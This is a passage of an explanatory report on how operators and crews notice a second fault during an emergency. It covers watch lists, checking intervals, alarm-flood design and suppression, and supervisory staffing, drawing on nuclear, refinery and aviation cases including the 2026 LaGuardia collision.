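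The rule would have been much more useful if it had assigned the check to a named pilot and set an interval for it. The aircraft hit the ground 94 seconds after the altitude chime. A pilot who looked at the altimeter every 30 seconds would have had at least two chances to notice the descent with more than half a minute left before impact.

### How the method fails

A status tree can fail to show a problem if one of its readings is wrong. Farley's heat-sink tree turns red only when no steam generator has a level above 6 per cent on its narrow-range gauge and the total feedwater flow is also 377 gallons a minute or less. In the American study, as Forester and colleagues explain, the false flow reading during the loss of feedwater kept a similar tree from turning red, so the crews had to notice the falling level themselves.

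Suppose, with invented numbers, that during a real loss of feedwater the flow and steam generator level readings each have an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly looking normal. A status tree that turns red only when both readings are bad will miss the loss about 2 per cent of the time, while one that turns red when either is bad will miss it only once in 10,000. However, steam generator levels drop after a reactor shutdown even when the emergency pumps work, so the second tree would often turn red falsely. It is probably better to keep the flow reading and add a deadline. If the level is still not recovering after a few minutes of apparent flow, the crew should treat the flow reading as false.

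Salem's trees use a more direct reading for core cooling. nostem's *EOP-CFST-1 — Critical Safety Function Status Trees* lists a red condition, for when the main coolant pumps are off, that combines high core-exit temperatures with a low water level in the reactor vessel itself. With that reading, operators have less need to infer how much water is around the core from the level in another tank.

The rules for interrupting a procedure can also delay the response to a particular fault. They delayed three of the American crews that already suspected a broken tube. One crew paused the heat-sink procedure to deal with stress on the reactor vessel, resumed the procedure, then went back to the vessel. The other two finished the heat-sink procedure before turning to the vessel. Protecting the vital functions first is still sensible, but somebody has to keep track of the fault that the crew has put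 aside.

Some conditions that apply at every step of a procedure are listed on a foldout page, which operators are meant to read when they start the procedure and keep open while they use it. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* reports that crews did not always read these pages first, sometimes read them without following the conditions, and sometimes failed to monitor a condition when it became relevant. Crews had similar problems with notes and cautions printed away from the steps they concerned. The paper gives no rates for these problems.

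A page of continuous conditions can also help. Three of the American crews used one to start emergency cooling between two and a half and three minutes after opening the heat-sink procedure. The crew that worked through the numbered steps took five minutes. With only one crew to compare with the other three, this is weak evidence that the page saved time. One of the three crews that used the page missed a step to stop the main coolant pumps, but the shift technical advisor caught the omission within a minute.

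Staff may stop using a page even if they read it at the start. At Salem, according to nostem, crews should not carry out the usual continuous steps while working through a red or purple procedure. This protects the urgent task from interruption, but any condition that must be watched in every emergency should therefore be listed outside those steps.

### The cost of opening another screen

In an older control room, each reading has a fixed place on a wall or panel. A computerised control room may have hundreds or thousands of displays, but only a few are visible at once, so operators have to open pages and arrange windows as well as run the plant.

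In *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2002) studied the extra work of managing an interface, using published research, expert interviews, visits to process-control sites and simulator studies. They found evidence that this work can draw operators' attention away from the plant. They also found that operators under heavy workload do less of it, and so fail to retrieve information they may need. A second anomaly is especially easy to miss this way, because an operator who does not suspect one has little reason to open the page that would show it.

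This is a good reason to keep the watch list on a display that is always visible, in a fixed place near where people work during an emergency. They may still not look at it or take in what it shows, but they won't have to decide, in the middle of the first emergency, that an apparently unrelated page is worth opening.

### Drawing up a watch list

The method can be adapted to any system with a few conditions that must not be lost. The people who run the system should draw up the list, together with someone who knows how its instruments fail.

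1. Start from the harms that matter most and write down the conditions that prevent them. Add equipment that can fail quickly. Pump-seal temperature is not among the readings in Farley's six trees, so the trees would show a seal failure only through its effects on the plant.
2. Choose at least two indicators for each condition that do not share a sensor, cable, power supply or computer. At least one should measure the result. A tank's level is better evidence that it is filling than a pump's flow, and a valve's position is better than a record of the command to close it.
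3. Suppose that each indicator in turn is stuck at a normal value, and check that the remaining ones would still reveal the problem.
4. Estimate the time to harm, from the moment the condition starts to fail until the damage is irreversible. Use the fastest case that could plausibly happen during another emergency.
5. Time the response in a drill, including how long people take to confirm the reading, find the instructions and carry them out.
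6. Set the checking interval. Name the person who checks, the place where they read the indicator, and the reading at which the crew must leave its current task.

The interval has to satisfy a simple condition:

checking interval + delay before the sign appears + response time < time to harm

The checking interval counts in full because the condition may start to fail just after someone has checked it.

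In the American study, the pump seals reached their limit as early as 7 minutes and 23 seconds after cooling stopped, so we use 7 minutes and 20 seconds as the time to harm in this worked example. After noticing the loss, the crews took between 37 seconds and 2 minutes 21 seconds to stop the main pumps. No crew started the backup pump, so the time for that step is a guess. We allow three and a half minutes for the whole response and assume that the loss of cooling shows on the panel at once.

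That leaves 3 minutes and 50 seconds for someone to notice. Checking every three and a half minutes is often enough. A check every 10 minutes would fall within the available time in only about 38 per cent of cases, and a check every 20 minutes in only about 19 per cent. Reducing the response time to two minutes would add a minute and a half for noticing, so practising the response can be as useful as checking more often.

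One check may not be enough. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the typical assumption is that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten when it is needed. If each check had the same failure rate, one check in the available time would leave a 10 per cent chance of a miss and two would leave 1 per cent. The real benefit of a second check would be smaller, since someone who has explained away a reading once will probably do so again. To guarantee two checks, the interval between checks would have to be no more than 1 minute and 55 seconds.

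Frequent checks also take time. Suppose a list has six conditions and each check takes ten seconds. Checking all six every 1 minute and 45 seconds would take 57 per cent of one person's time, which is unrealistic for anyone also handling the first emergency. If only the seals need checking that often and the other five conditions can wait five minutes, checking takes about 26 per cent. Giving every item the same short interval as a precaution could therefore make checks of the whole list less reliable.

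When no practical interval between checks is short enough, the operation needs an automatic response or a system that fails more slowly. GE Vernova claims that in the accidents its BWRX-300 reactor is designed to withstand, operators do not need to actively monitor critical safety functions to support their near-term actions. This is the vendor's own claim, but lengthening the time to harm is a sound aim. If the pump seals could survive for an hour without cooling, a check every 20 minutes would be enough.

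## Designing alarms that still inform during an alarm flood

Alarms have to cover the time between a person's checks, even when that person works through a watch list on schedule. They do this well when they arrive one at a time. In a large emergency, they can arrive every few seconds, and the alarm for a second anomaly is then one line among hundreds from the first emergency.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

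On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and started a fire. The operators kept trying to run the unit that cracks heavy oil into lighter products. A valve on that unit had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Because the valve was closed, liquid built up behind it, spilled into the flare system and filled a drum there. About five hours after the storm, a pipe leading from the drum broke. Roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

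The storm's effects were the first emergency and the filling drum was the second anomaly. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists an excessive number of alarms among the causes because they made the operators' response less effective. It also lists the false valve indication, screens that gave no overview of the process, a change to the plant that nobody had assessed, and the attempts to keep the unit running, so better alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion.

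HSE reported 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or 25 a minute. If an operator needs 15 seconds to read and understand each alarm, they can get through only four a minute. An alarm for a second anomaly that looks like all the others therefore has about a 16 per cent chance of being read as it arrives. Two operators who divided the alarms perfectly would raise that to 32 per cent.

Reading the alarms in order would be worse. One operator would get through 44 in the 11 minutes before the pipe broke. The forty-fourth arrived less than two minutes in, so the operator would not have reached any alarm that came after that.

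*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute during a major incident at a nuclear power station. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms came on in the first few minutes. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), the operators couldn't tell the sounds of important alarms from the rest, and a single button stopped all the sounds and flashing.

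### What the standards ask for

Most guidance on industrial alarms comes from three documents. An association of companies that run industrial plants first published the EEMUA 191 guide in 1999 and has revised it since. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. Engineers still commonly use the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, and the second edition of IEC 62682 dates from 2022.

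In the two standards, an alarm is an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A signal that the operator doesn't need to act on is therefore not an alarm. For example, "Backup pump started" is a status message and belongs on another screen.

Designers then base each alarm's priority on how bad the consequences would be if nobody responded and how long the operator has to respond. An alarm for lost seal cooling would get a high priority, since the loss can wreck a pump in under eight minutes. An alarm for a tank that will take three hours to overflow might get a low priority, even if the damage would be just as expensive.

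The standards also recommend keeping high-priority alarms rare. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the EEMUA and ISA split as 5 per cent high priority, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low. The Milford Haven arithmetic shows why this matters. The table assumes one operator who reads four alarms a minute, always takes high-priority alarms first, and otherwise picks at random.

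| Alarm system during a flood of 25 a minute | Alarms competing with the second anomaly's alarm, per minute | Chance that the operator reads it |
|---|---|---|
| No priorities | 25 | 16% |
| Half the alarms removed | 12.5 | 32% |
| Three quarters removed | 6.25 | 64% |
| None removed, 80% marked high | 20 | 20% |
| None removed, 5% marked high | 1.25 | Nearly certain |

The first three rows assume that the second anomaly's alarm is not among those removed, and the last two assume that it has a high priority. A good priority scheme can therefore help more than removing three quarters of the alarms, but only if designers don't mark everything as urgent.

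Fixed priorities can be wrong during an alarm flood because designers usually set them one alarm at a time, as if the rest of the plant were working normally. The failure of one cooling-water pump out of three may deserve a low priority when the other two are running, but it deserves the highest if they are already down. Software that adjusts priorities to the state of the plant should therefore be able to raise them as well as lower them.

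### Target rates and the evidence for them

*Advances in alarm data analysis* (Lucke, Chioua and colleagues) describes an alarm flood as a time when alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage. Under ISA-18.2, a flood begins when one operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the count drops below five. EEMUA's best-known benchmarks cover both normal running and the period after a major upset.

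| Alarms per operator in ten minutes | Situation | EEMUA's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | Normal running | Very likely to be acceptable |
| 2 | Normal running | Manageable |
| 5 | Normal running | Likely to be over-demanding |
| More than 10 | Normal running | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| Under 10 | First ten minutes after an upset | Should be manageable |
| 20 to 100 | First ten minutes after an upset | Hard to cope with |
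| More than 100 | First ten minutes after an upset | Definitely excessive |

At its average rate, Milford Haven would have had 250.

These limits are based more on experience than on experiment. In the 1990s, HSE commissioned a survey of British alarm practice that contributed to the EEMUA guide. Honeywell's *Synopsis* of an engineering colloquium describes the survey as based on site visits and questionnaires. Those methods are a good way to learn what operators find tolerable, but they don't reliably show the rate at which operators start to miss alarms, since people can't report alarms they never noticed.

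Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes a later experiment that found a higher threshold. Students handled alarms at different rates and did about equally well at every rate from one to ten in ten minutes, which seems to contradict EEMUA's view of rates near ten. They did significantly worse at 20, but their performance at that rate was about 40 per cent better when the display grouped the alarms by priority.

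The researchers then tested refinery operators and pipeline controllers for an hour at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Using working operators was a clear improvement, but even the highest rate was less than an eighth of the average at Milford Haven, so we can learn little from either experiment about a real flood.

A target alarm rate is still useful for spotting a bad alarm system on an ordinary day, but it is a weak safeguard against missing a second anomaly. A plant can average one alarm every ten minutes over a year and still produce 250 in ten minutes of an emergency.

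### Helping people decide whether to look

David Woods, who co-wrote *Behind Human Error*, argued in 1995 that the number of alarms is only part of the problem. An alarm is meant to redirect attention, and it usually reaches someone who is already busy with something important. That person has to decide whether the new signal is worth an interruption, but with most alarms they can only find out by stopping to read it, which is itself an interruption.

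Woods proposed signals that people can judge with little effort while still attending to their current task. Each signal should give some information about what has changed and how much it matters. In some older nuclear control rooms, mechanical counters clicked as the control rods moved. An operator facing the other way could hear an unusual burst of clicking and decide whether to turn round.

Ten alarms whose sound and position show which system is in trouble, and how urgent the problem is, may therefore take less of an operator's attention than three identical buzzes. Cutting the number of alarms isn't enough if operators still have to open and read each remaining one to tell them apart.

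The students did better with alarms grouped by priority, which fits the argument, since grouping let them see where to look first. But putting more meaning into a signal doesn't always help. When Stanton and Baber compared spoken alarms with text in *Comparing Verbal Media for Alarm Handling*, participants took longer to respond to speech and handled the faults about as well either way.

Speech also arrives one word at a time. If 25 alarms go off in a minute and each message lasts three seconds, that minute's alarms take 75 seconds to speak. Spoken warnings can work for a few conditions, as they did for the pilots who needed to know that a storm had moved, but a control room can't use them for every alarm.

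### Removing alarms

The easiest alarms to remove are the ones that repeat. A tank level that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm dozens of times. The usual cure is a dead band, which *OperAItor* (2026), a test of AI agents on a simulated chemical plant, defines for a high alarm with limit L and band h:

alarm on when reading ≥ L; alarm off when reading < L − h

With a limit of 80 per cent and a deadband of 2 percentage points, a level that wobbles between 79 and 81 raises one alarm, which stays on. A delay also limits repeated alarms by raising the alarm only after the reading has stayed past its limit for, say, ten seconds.

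Both have drawbacks. A delay reduces the time available to respond. One American crew had 75 seconds left when it noticed that its pump seals had lost cooling, and a 30-second delay on that alarm would have cut that to 45 seconds.

The dead band's drawback is easier to overlook. If the first emergency has already pushed a level past its limit, the alarm is on, and a second fault that pushes the level further won't set off a new one. For the second fault to produce a new signal, the designer needs to add a second limit further out or an alarm on how fast the level is changing.

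*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* cites work that cut alarms on helicopter flights by 80 per cent, and an analysis of a three-day alarm flood in which two main alarms would have been enough. These figures are evidence that most alarms in a flood are redundant. But the analysts worked out which alarms were needed after the flood, and a designer doesn't know in advance which ones the next flood will require.

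*Suppressing Spurious Causal Chains in Alarm-Triggered Alarm Phenomena* warns that putting an alarm on every variable related to a fault causes floods, and recommends choosing a subset. Leaving out duplicates is sensible, but the subset should keep alarms on at least two independent indicators for any condition on the watch list.

### Suppressing alarms by plant state

Many alarms that are informative during normal operation are uninformative in an emergency. When a reactor shuts down, dozens of readings move past their normal limits because the plant is working as intended. An alarm system can detect the shutdown and withhold those alarms.

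The NRC's Halden report distinguishes three ways of handling alarms. *Filtering* deletes alarms so that nobody can see them. *Suppression* keeps them off the main display but lets operators call them up. *Dynamic prioritisation* leaves them in view but moves them to a separate, low-priority list.

Rules for withholding alarms carry very different risks. One of the safest withholds a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm for the same reading has come on, since any reading above the high-high limit is also above the high limit. A riskier rule withholds alarms for the expected effects of a known cause, such as the low-flow alarm after a pump stops. But a blocked valve also causes low flow, and if the rule is still active after the pump restarts, the low-flow alarm won't alert the operator to the blockage.

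The most dangerous rule withholds minor alarms during a major event. It sounds reasonable and removes the most alarms when people are busiest, but it is also very likely to hide a second anomaly, because a fault that will be serious in ten minutes often begins as a minor one.

Suppressing the alarms expected in one emergency can hide a second. When a steam line breaks, the reactor's coolant cools and shrinks, so its pressure falls. A designer who has studied steam-line breaks will mark the low-pressure alarm as expected and suppress it. But a ruptured steam generator tube also lowers the pressure, so suppressing the alarm leaves the crew with one fewer sign of this fault, which half the Halden crews were late in isolating.

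Suppressing the first low-pressure alarm loses almost no information, because a steam-line break triggers it whether or not a tube has also ruptured. But keeping the alarm suppressed hides useful information if the pressure continues to fall after the valves have closed off the broken line.

A suppression rule needs an expected range and an expiry time. After a steam-line break, for example, the rule could withhold the low-pressure alarm for ten minutes, as long as the pressure stays above the lowest value that the break alone would cause. If the pressure drops below that value, or is still low after ten minutes, the system raises a new alarm. The rule should also be triggered by a measured condition, such as closed valves, rather than by the crew's diagnosis. If the crew has misdiagnosed the emergency, suppression based on that diagnosis will hide the evidence that could correct it.

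The software can also do the reverse of suppression, which may be even more valuable, and raise an alarm when something expected does not happen, such as a control rod failing to drop after a shutdown. An operator is unlikely to notice a missing line in a list of 200. But these alarms add to the flood, and the NRC's report found that researchers had not properly tested their effect. Such alarms are probably best kept for a few vital actions.

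Imperfect suppression can still be better than none. In the Milford Haven example, removing three quarters of the alarms raised the chance of reading the second anomaly's alarm from 16 to 64 per cent, provided that alarm was not removed too. If the rules wrongly removed it half the time, the chance would be 32 per cent, still twice the chance without suppression.

That average combines very different cases, though. Without suppression, any second anomaly has a small chance of being noticed. With suppression, some have a good chance, but those that most resemble the first emergency have none. Anything on the watch list should therefore be exempt from suppression, even if the exemption brings back a few useless alarms.

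Suppression by cause also requires knowing how the parts of the system depend on each other. *Alarm flood reduction in critical infrastructures* (2025) notes that people who run energy or traffic systems often see components in isolation, which prevents effective alarm reduction. A company without this knowledge is better off starting with dead bands and priorities.

### First-out displays and grouped alarms

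A first-out display marks whichever alarm came first, on the theory that the first alarm is closest to the cause. The theory holds up fairly well. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, simulated alarm storms on telephone and data networks where they knew the true cause. Picking the device with the earliest critical alarm identified the cause 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a large language model given the same information. On alarms from a real network operator, the same rule was right 77 per cent of the time.

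However, when a second anomaly starts later, a first-out display still marks the alarm from the first emergency, which gives the crew one more reason to keep looking there. Giving each system its own first-out marker largely fixes this. If seal cooling fails twenty minutes into a steam leak, the display marks its alarm because it is the first in the seal-cooling group.

Grouping cuts clutter by combining related alarms into one light or line. In an experiment by Fink and colleagues (1992), reviewed in the NRC's report, licensed operators did better when alarms were grouped by system and function. But if the first emergency has already lit "feedwater trouble", a second feedwater fault may not visibly change anything. The light has to start flashing again for each new alarm, and the operator needs a quick way to see which alarm it was.

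Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* reports a plant trial in which a display's effectiveness depended partly on the operator's strategy for responding to alarms. Even on a good display, an operator who acknowledges a whole page of alarms to stop the noise will lose most of the benefit of grouping. Acknowledging an alarm records that someone pressed a button, but it doesn't change anything in the plant or show that anyone read the message.

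At Halden, operators could acknowledge several alarms together, but only those currently on the screen. That is a sensible limit, and easy to copy.

### Distinct sounds and a reserved channel

If every alarm makes the same sound, the sound carries no information once the flood begins. The Halden system had one sound for first-priority alarms, which continued until an operator silenced it, and another for second-priority alarms, which stopped by itself. Operators could learn something about an alarm's urgency without reading anything, much as Woods recommended. But a persistent sound distracts people, and the Three Mile Island operators complained that the constant buzzing made their job harder. Busy people may not hear the sound, so a distinct sound should accompany a visible sign.

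A reserved channel gives a few critical conditions a place that no other alarm can use. This could be a row of lights above the main screens, one for each condition on the watch list. The operators at Halden recommended a similar design, with the key alarms on fixed tiles and the details in a list.

The channel can be outside the control room. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a physics experiment in which critical alarms trigger notifications at any hour, while non-critical ones outside working hours wait until the next working day. Critical alarms also go to the laboratory's dispatch office, which has a prioritised list of experts to call. If other alarms swamped the person on site, somebody else would still hear about the critical one.

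A reserved channel that works well tends to attract so many additions that it stops being useful. Everyone responsible for a piece of equipment can think of a reason to add it, and after a few years ten lights have become a hundred. Fixing the number of places helps, because a new item then has to replace an old one. The other risk is that a crew may see all ten lights dark and conclude that nothing else is wrong, when the second anomaly isn't among the ten that the lights cover.

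### What happened when crews tried different alarm systems

Three older experiments measured something close to the detection of a second anomaly, and they disagree. All three appear in the NRC's review.

In 1985, Baker and colleagues had seven two-person crews handle 12 simulated scenarios. Crews detected 81 per cent of events that came early in a scenario and only 51 per cent of those that came late. The drop is a strong reason to worry about later faults, though late events may have been harder to spot for other reasons. Filtering out about half the alarms made little difference, even though, by the simple arithmetic above, it should have doubled the chance of reading the right one. Perhaps the crews had time to read the alarms but were too committed to the first fault to take them in, in which case fewer alarms would not help much.

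Fujita (1988, 1989) obtained a better result with nine crews of three. His system mostly left alarms in view and coloured them red for faults that needed action, yellow for caution and green for status. The system did not change how fast crews identified the first fault, but they found a second malfunction significantly faster in three of four scenarios. Fujita concluded that the system had made them less fixated on the first.

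Fink and colleagues tested 15 licensed operators on an alarm simulator. In one condition, a screen withheld the alarms that normally follow a reactor and turbine shutdown. With this screen, operators missed half as many "maverick" alarms, those that don't usually occur in a shutdown, as with ordinary alarm tiles. One operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms helped crews understand what was happening.

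The most likely explanation for these differing results is that which alarms stand out matters more than how many remain. Fujita's colours and Fink's screen both made an unusual alarm look unusual. Baker's filter shortened the list but apparently left the second event looking much like the other alarms on it. The studies also differed in their scenarios, crews and control rooms, so this explanation is a guess with some support.

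The larger Halden study of 2000 was designed to separate these effects. Six two-person crews from the Loviisa nuclear station in Finland each completed 16 trials. The researchers varied whether alarms appeared as tiles, as a mixture of tiles and lists, or within diagrams of the plant. They also varied how many alarms the software removed, and whether it suppressed those alarms or moved them to a low-priority list. The full set of tiles covered about 1,400 alarms across eight screens.

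Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them well, and the alarm designs made only modest differences. This is reassuring about the designs, all of which followed the NRC's guidance, but it is weaker evidence that a good alarm system prevents misses, because no crew missed a disturbance. The twelve operators were experienced and had plenty of other information on their screens, so they could work around a display they disliked. An operation whose staff have little besides the alarm list can't count on the same result.

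The operators' comments are more informative than their scores. They preferred the greatest reduction, which removed about 75 per cent of alarms, and they identified nothing important missing in any of the 16 scenarios. They also preferred suppressing alarms to putting them on a separate low-priority list, because they feared the list would distract them or that somebody might read it by mistake.

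That preference is reasonable for the fault a crew knows about, but the alarm for a second anomaly may be on the suppressed list, which operators have to open to see. Having somebody who isn't fixing the first fault check the list on a schedule, perhaps every five minutes, would give some of the benefits of both suppressing alarms and showing them.

The operators were reluctant to scroll through the message list and abandoned it when alarms were numerous. If a screen shows 30 lines and alarms arrive at 25 a minute, each new alarm drops off the first page after 72 seconds. Kragt (1984) had similarly found that 24 trainee chemical operators did worse with a running list than with fixed lights, especially when alarms were frequent. Lists are better for working out the order of events afterwards.

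### Software that recognises a flood

Researchers have recently tried to identify the emergency from the flood itself, using software that compares the incoming alarms with a library of past floods and reports the closest match, ideally within the first few minutes. Manca and Fay, in *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods*, explain that earlier methods worked poorly on ambiguous sequences and on floods unlike any in the library. Their method uses a wider range of features of how alarms come and go, and is meant to balance recognising known floods against flagging unknown ones.

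This can help the crew diagnose the first emergency faster, which would leave them more time for everything else. Its value for noticing a second anomaly is doubtful. Two simultaneous faults produce a mixture of alarms. If 90 per cent of them come from a familiar emergency, a classifier will probably report that emergency with high confidence, and the crew will be even less inclined to look further. Some methods also discard alarms that don't fit the match as irrelevant.

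A crew looking for a second anomaly would want to see the alarms that the diagnosed emergency does not explain. A display could list them, which would extend Fink's treatment of maverick alarms from reactor shutdowns to any known flood. It would need careful testing, because an incomplete library would fill the list with harmless alarms.

The evidence so far comes largely from simulations. In the 2026 thesis *Enhanced clustering and classification of alarm floods based on an information-theoretic approach*, Jandaghi Anaraki tested the methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used for decades. A buyer should ask how the software performs on floods that contain two faults, and on the buyer's own records.

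Alarms still need good priorities when a language model handles the flood. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) describes a system that summarises a plant's state for a model. When alarms flood in, the system shortens the summary by dropping material in a fixed order of priority. It could drop a second anomaly with a badly chosen priority before the summary reaches the model.

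### Replaying a flood

An engineer can test much of this without a crew, using the alarm log from a real emergency or a large drill. The engineer adds the alarms that a particular second anomaly would have raised, varying when they start from run to run, and puts the combined log through the plant's actual suppression rules and displays. For each run, the engineer records whether the new alarm appeared, whether anything visible changed when it did, and how long it stayed on the first page.

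Ten conditions on a watch list and eight plausible emergencies give 80 combinations, which software can replay in an afternoon. If the condition's alarm never appears in one of these combinations, the alarm rules have a fault that operators cannot make up for by being more alert. The engineer should also replay each flood with one sensor stuck at a normal value.

The combinations that pass still have to work for operators, and plants already hold some evidence about how operators respond to alarms. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) notes that control systems log operators' manual actions but companies rarely analyse the logs, and it looks for measures in such data that could predict whether an operator will respond correctly to an alarm. Even a simple count of acknowledgements is useful. If operators acknowledged 60 alarms within ten seconds during the last emergency, they were clearing the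 screen without reading each alarm, and they would have cleared an alarm for a second anomaly along with the rest.

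## Assigning a person to watch the rest of the system

During an alarm flood, the people dealing with the first emergency may have no time to read each message, so someone else has to. Nuclear plants, airlines and fire services have standing arrangements meant to give one person a wider view. There is little direct evidence of how often that person catches a second anomaly.

### Advisors, monitoring pilots and incident commanders

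After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every American nuclear plant to have a shift technical advisor, usually an engineer, who understands how the plant behaves in an accident. The advisor works out what the plant is doing and advises the shift supervisor, but doesn't operate the controls. At many plants, the advisor also checks the critical safety functions. In 1985 the NRC let plants combine the post with that of a senior operator. This saves a position, but it can leave the advisor with duties in the emergency response.

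The accident gives some support to the idea. The stuck relief valve leaked for more than two hours, until the crew closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but he also testified that the crew did so because they could think of nothing else to do. If the first account is right, someone who had not spent two hours relying on the crew's explanation found what the crew had missed.

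The American simulator study gives weaker support. The advisor who quickly caught a skipped step had found an omission, not a new fault, and the four crews that noticed the loss of seal cooling too late also had advisors. Three of those crews were waiting for their advisor's confirmation, which made the advisor part of the response.

In an airliner, one pilot flies and the other is the *pilot monitoring*, who checks the flight path and the first pilot's actions. Airlines used to call this person the "pilot not flying", which didn't mention monitoring. The pilot monitoring usually also works the radio and reads the checklists, and in an emergency all of these tasks grow at once.

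The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers, 1978 through 1990* (1994) found failures to monitor or challenge in 31 of 37 accidents. The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of them, although captains and first officers normally share the flying. This suggests that first officers find it harder to correct captains than captains do to correct first officers, though another reason may be that captains take over in difficult conditions. The review covers only accidents, so it can't show how often monitoring pilots prevent them.

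At a large fire, the incident commander assigns the work and does none of it. The command system that American fire services use also provides for a safety officer, who can stop an unsafe act without asking the commander. The nearest test of hands-off leadership is a hospital study, *Leadership of Resuscitation Teams* (Cooper and Wakelam, 1999), which found that teams worked less effectively when the leader joined in the physical work. However, a leader may join in because the team is already struggling, and the study measured how well teams resuscitated patients, not whether they noticed a second problem.

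### The LaGuardia collision

On the night of 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and six other people were seriously injured. Most of what follows comes from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), which the board may still revise.

Two controllers, with about 18 and 19 years' experience, were on duty in the tower. The local controller was responsible for the runways and the aircraft using them. The ground controller was responsible for the taxiways and was also the controller-in-charge, whose duties included monitoring the volume of traffic.

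At 23:31:42 the crew of another aircraft declared an emergency near one of the terminals. According to the Associated Press, the aircraft was a United Airlines jet that had abandoned two take-offs, and its crew had reported a strong odour in the cabin. The ground controller began coordinating with the aircraft, the ramp staff and the fire crews. The local controller took over transmitting on both radio frequencies.

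| Time | Event | Seconds before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | Local controller clears the jet to land | 137 |
| 23:35:47 | Another transmission blocks the fire crews' first call to the tower | 97 |
| 23:36:51 | Red warning lights come on where the taxiway meets the runway | 33 |
| 23:37:04 | Local controller clears the truck to cross | 20 |
| 23:37:12 | Local controller first tells the truck to stop | 12 |
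| 23:37:17 | Jet's main wheels touch down | 7 |
| 23:37:20 | Local controller tells the truck to stop again | 4 |

The United emergency was the first emergency. The second anomaly was a truck and a jet heading for the same point on a runway, and the first emergency had caused it, because the truck was on its way to the United aircraft. The local controller noticed the conflict about eight seconds after creating it, having given a taxi instruction to another aircraft in between. Somebody did detect the second anomaly, then, but too late for the truck to stop, so it counts as a miss. (Early news reports put the clearance 12 seconds before touchdown. The times in the preliminary report give 13.)

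The tower also had a surface radar system called ASDE-X, which warns controllers when it predicts a collision on a runway. It gave no alert. None of the seven emergency vehicles carried a transponder, and they were standing so close together that the system showed only two targets. It could not establish a reliable track for the truck, so it had nothing to compare with the jet's track.

The red lights did work. The same system controls them, but they need only the track of the approaching aircraft. Two warnings from one system can therefore fail for different reasons. The lights stayed red until the truck was about to enter the runway, and investigators have not explained why it kept going.

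The driver of a second emergency vehicle also spotted the jet and called "stop stop stop" over the radio. The first truck's water turret operator remembered hearing those words on the tower frequency, but he didn't know who they were for. He understood only when he heard a call that named his truck, and by then the truck had entered the runway.

### Who was available to watch

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told reporters that she "would caution against pointing fingers at controllers and saying distraction was involved". She described the tower as having a heavy workload. Her caution is sound, because "distraction" suggests that a controller's attention wandered from the job, when the local controller was doing two jobs and the emergency had taken up the only other person in the tower.

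The person whose duties included watching the overall traffic was handling the emergency. Having a hands-off commander is meant to prevent this, but it happens easily because the person in charge is often the natural choice to handle something unusual.

LaGuardia had a rule meant to keep the two jobs apart. Reuters' *LaGuardia Controller Staffing May Have Violated Procedures Night of Collision, Document Shows* (2026) quotes a tower document that bars controllers from combining positions into one before midnight. The rule followed a 1997 collision there, when one controller was making every radio call, according to ABC7 New York's *Staffers may have violated procedure night of deadly LaGuardia plane collision*. When the 2026 collision happened at about 23:37, the airport had handled 70 flights since 22:00, compared with an average of 53 for that period. The NTSB has not said whether the controllers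 broke the rule. Two people normally worked that shift, so the rule could work only if nothing else occupied one of them.

In August 2026, news organisations reported that the FAA was moving to fire two LaGuardia controllers other than the two on duty at the time of the crash. In *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early* (Funk, 2026), an unnamed official said the pair should still have been at the airport and could have provided crucial backup. In NPR's *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (2026), a former LaGuardia controller said that leaving early, known as an "early shove", was not uncommon. NPR had not confirmed that the two controllers left early.

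Ryan points out in *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers* that the discipline does not establish that the two controllers' absence contributed to the crash. Controllers often leave early when a required break falls at the end of a shift, so these two might have been on a break had they stayed. Controllers on a break can help only if someone in the tower realises they are needed and calls them, which takes attention from the people who have least to spare.

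The board had not issued a final report by early October 2026. McMichael, Sweeney and colleagues (2026) reported in April, in *Runway warning lights were functioning before deadly LaGuardia Airport collision*, that the final report would take 12 to 24 months.

The NTSB dealt with a similar staffing question after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. It lists controller workload and the combining of positions among the safety issues. Its presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) adds that the tower's procedures gave supervisors no guidance or tool for identifying risks as they arose. A supervisor therefore had to judge whether the tower was too busy while also handling other work. A written trigger is better, such as "when either controller starts coordinating an emergency, call in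 a third".

### Five pilots on Qantas 32

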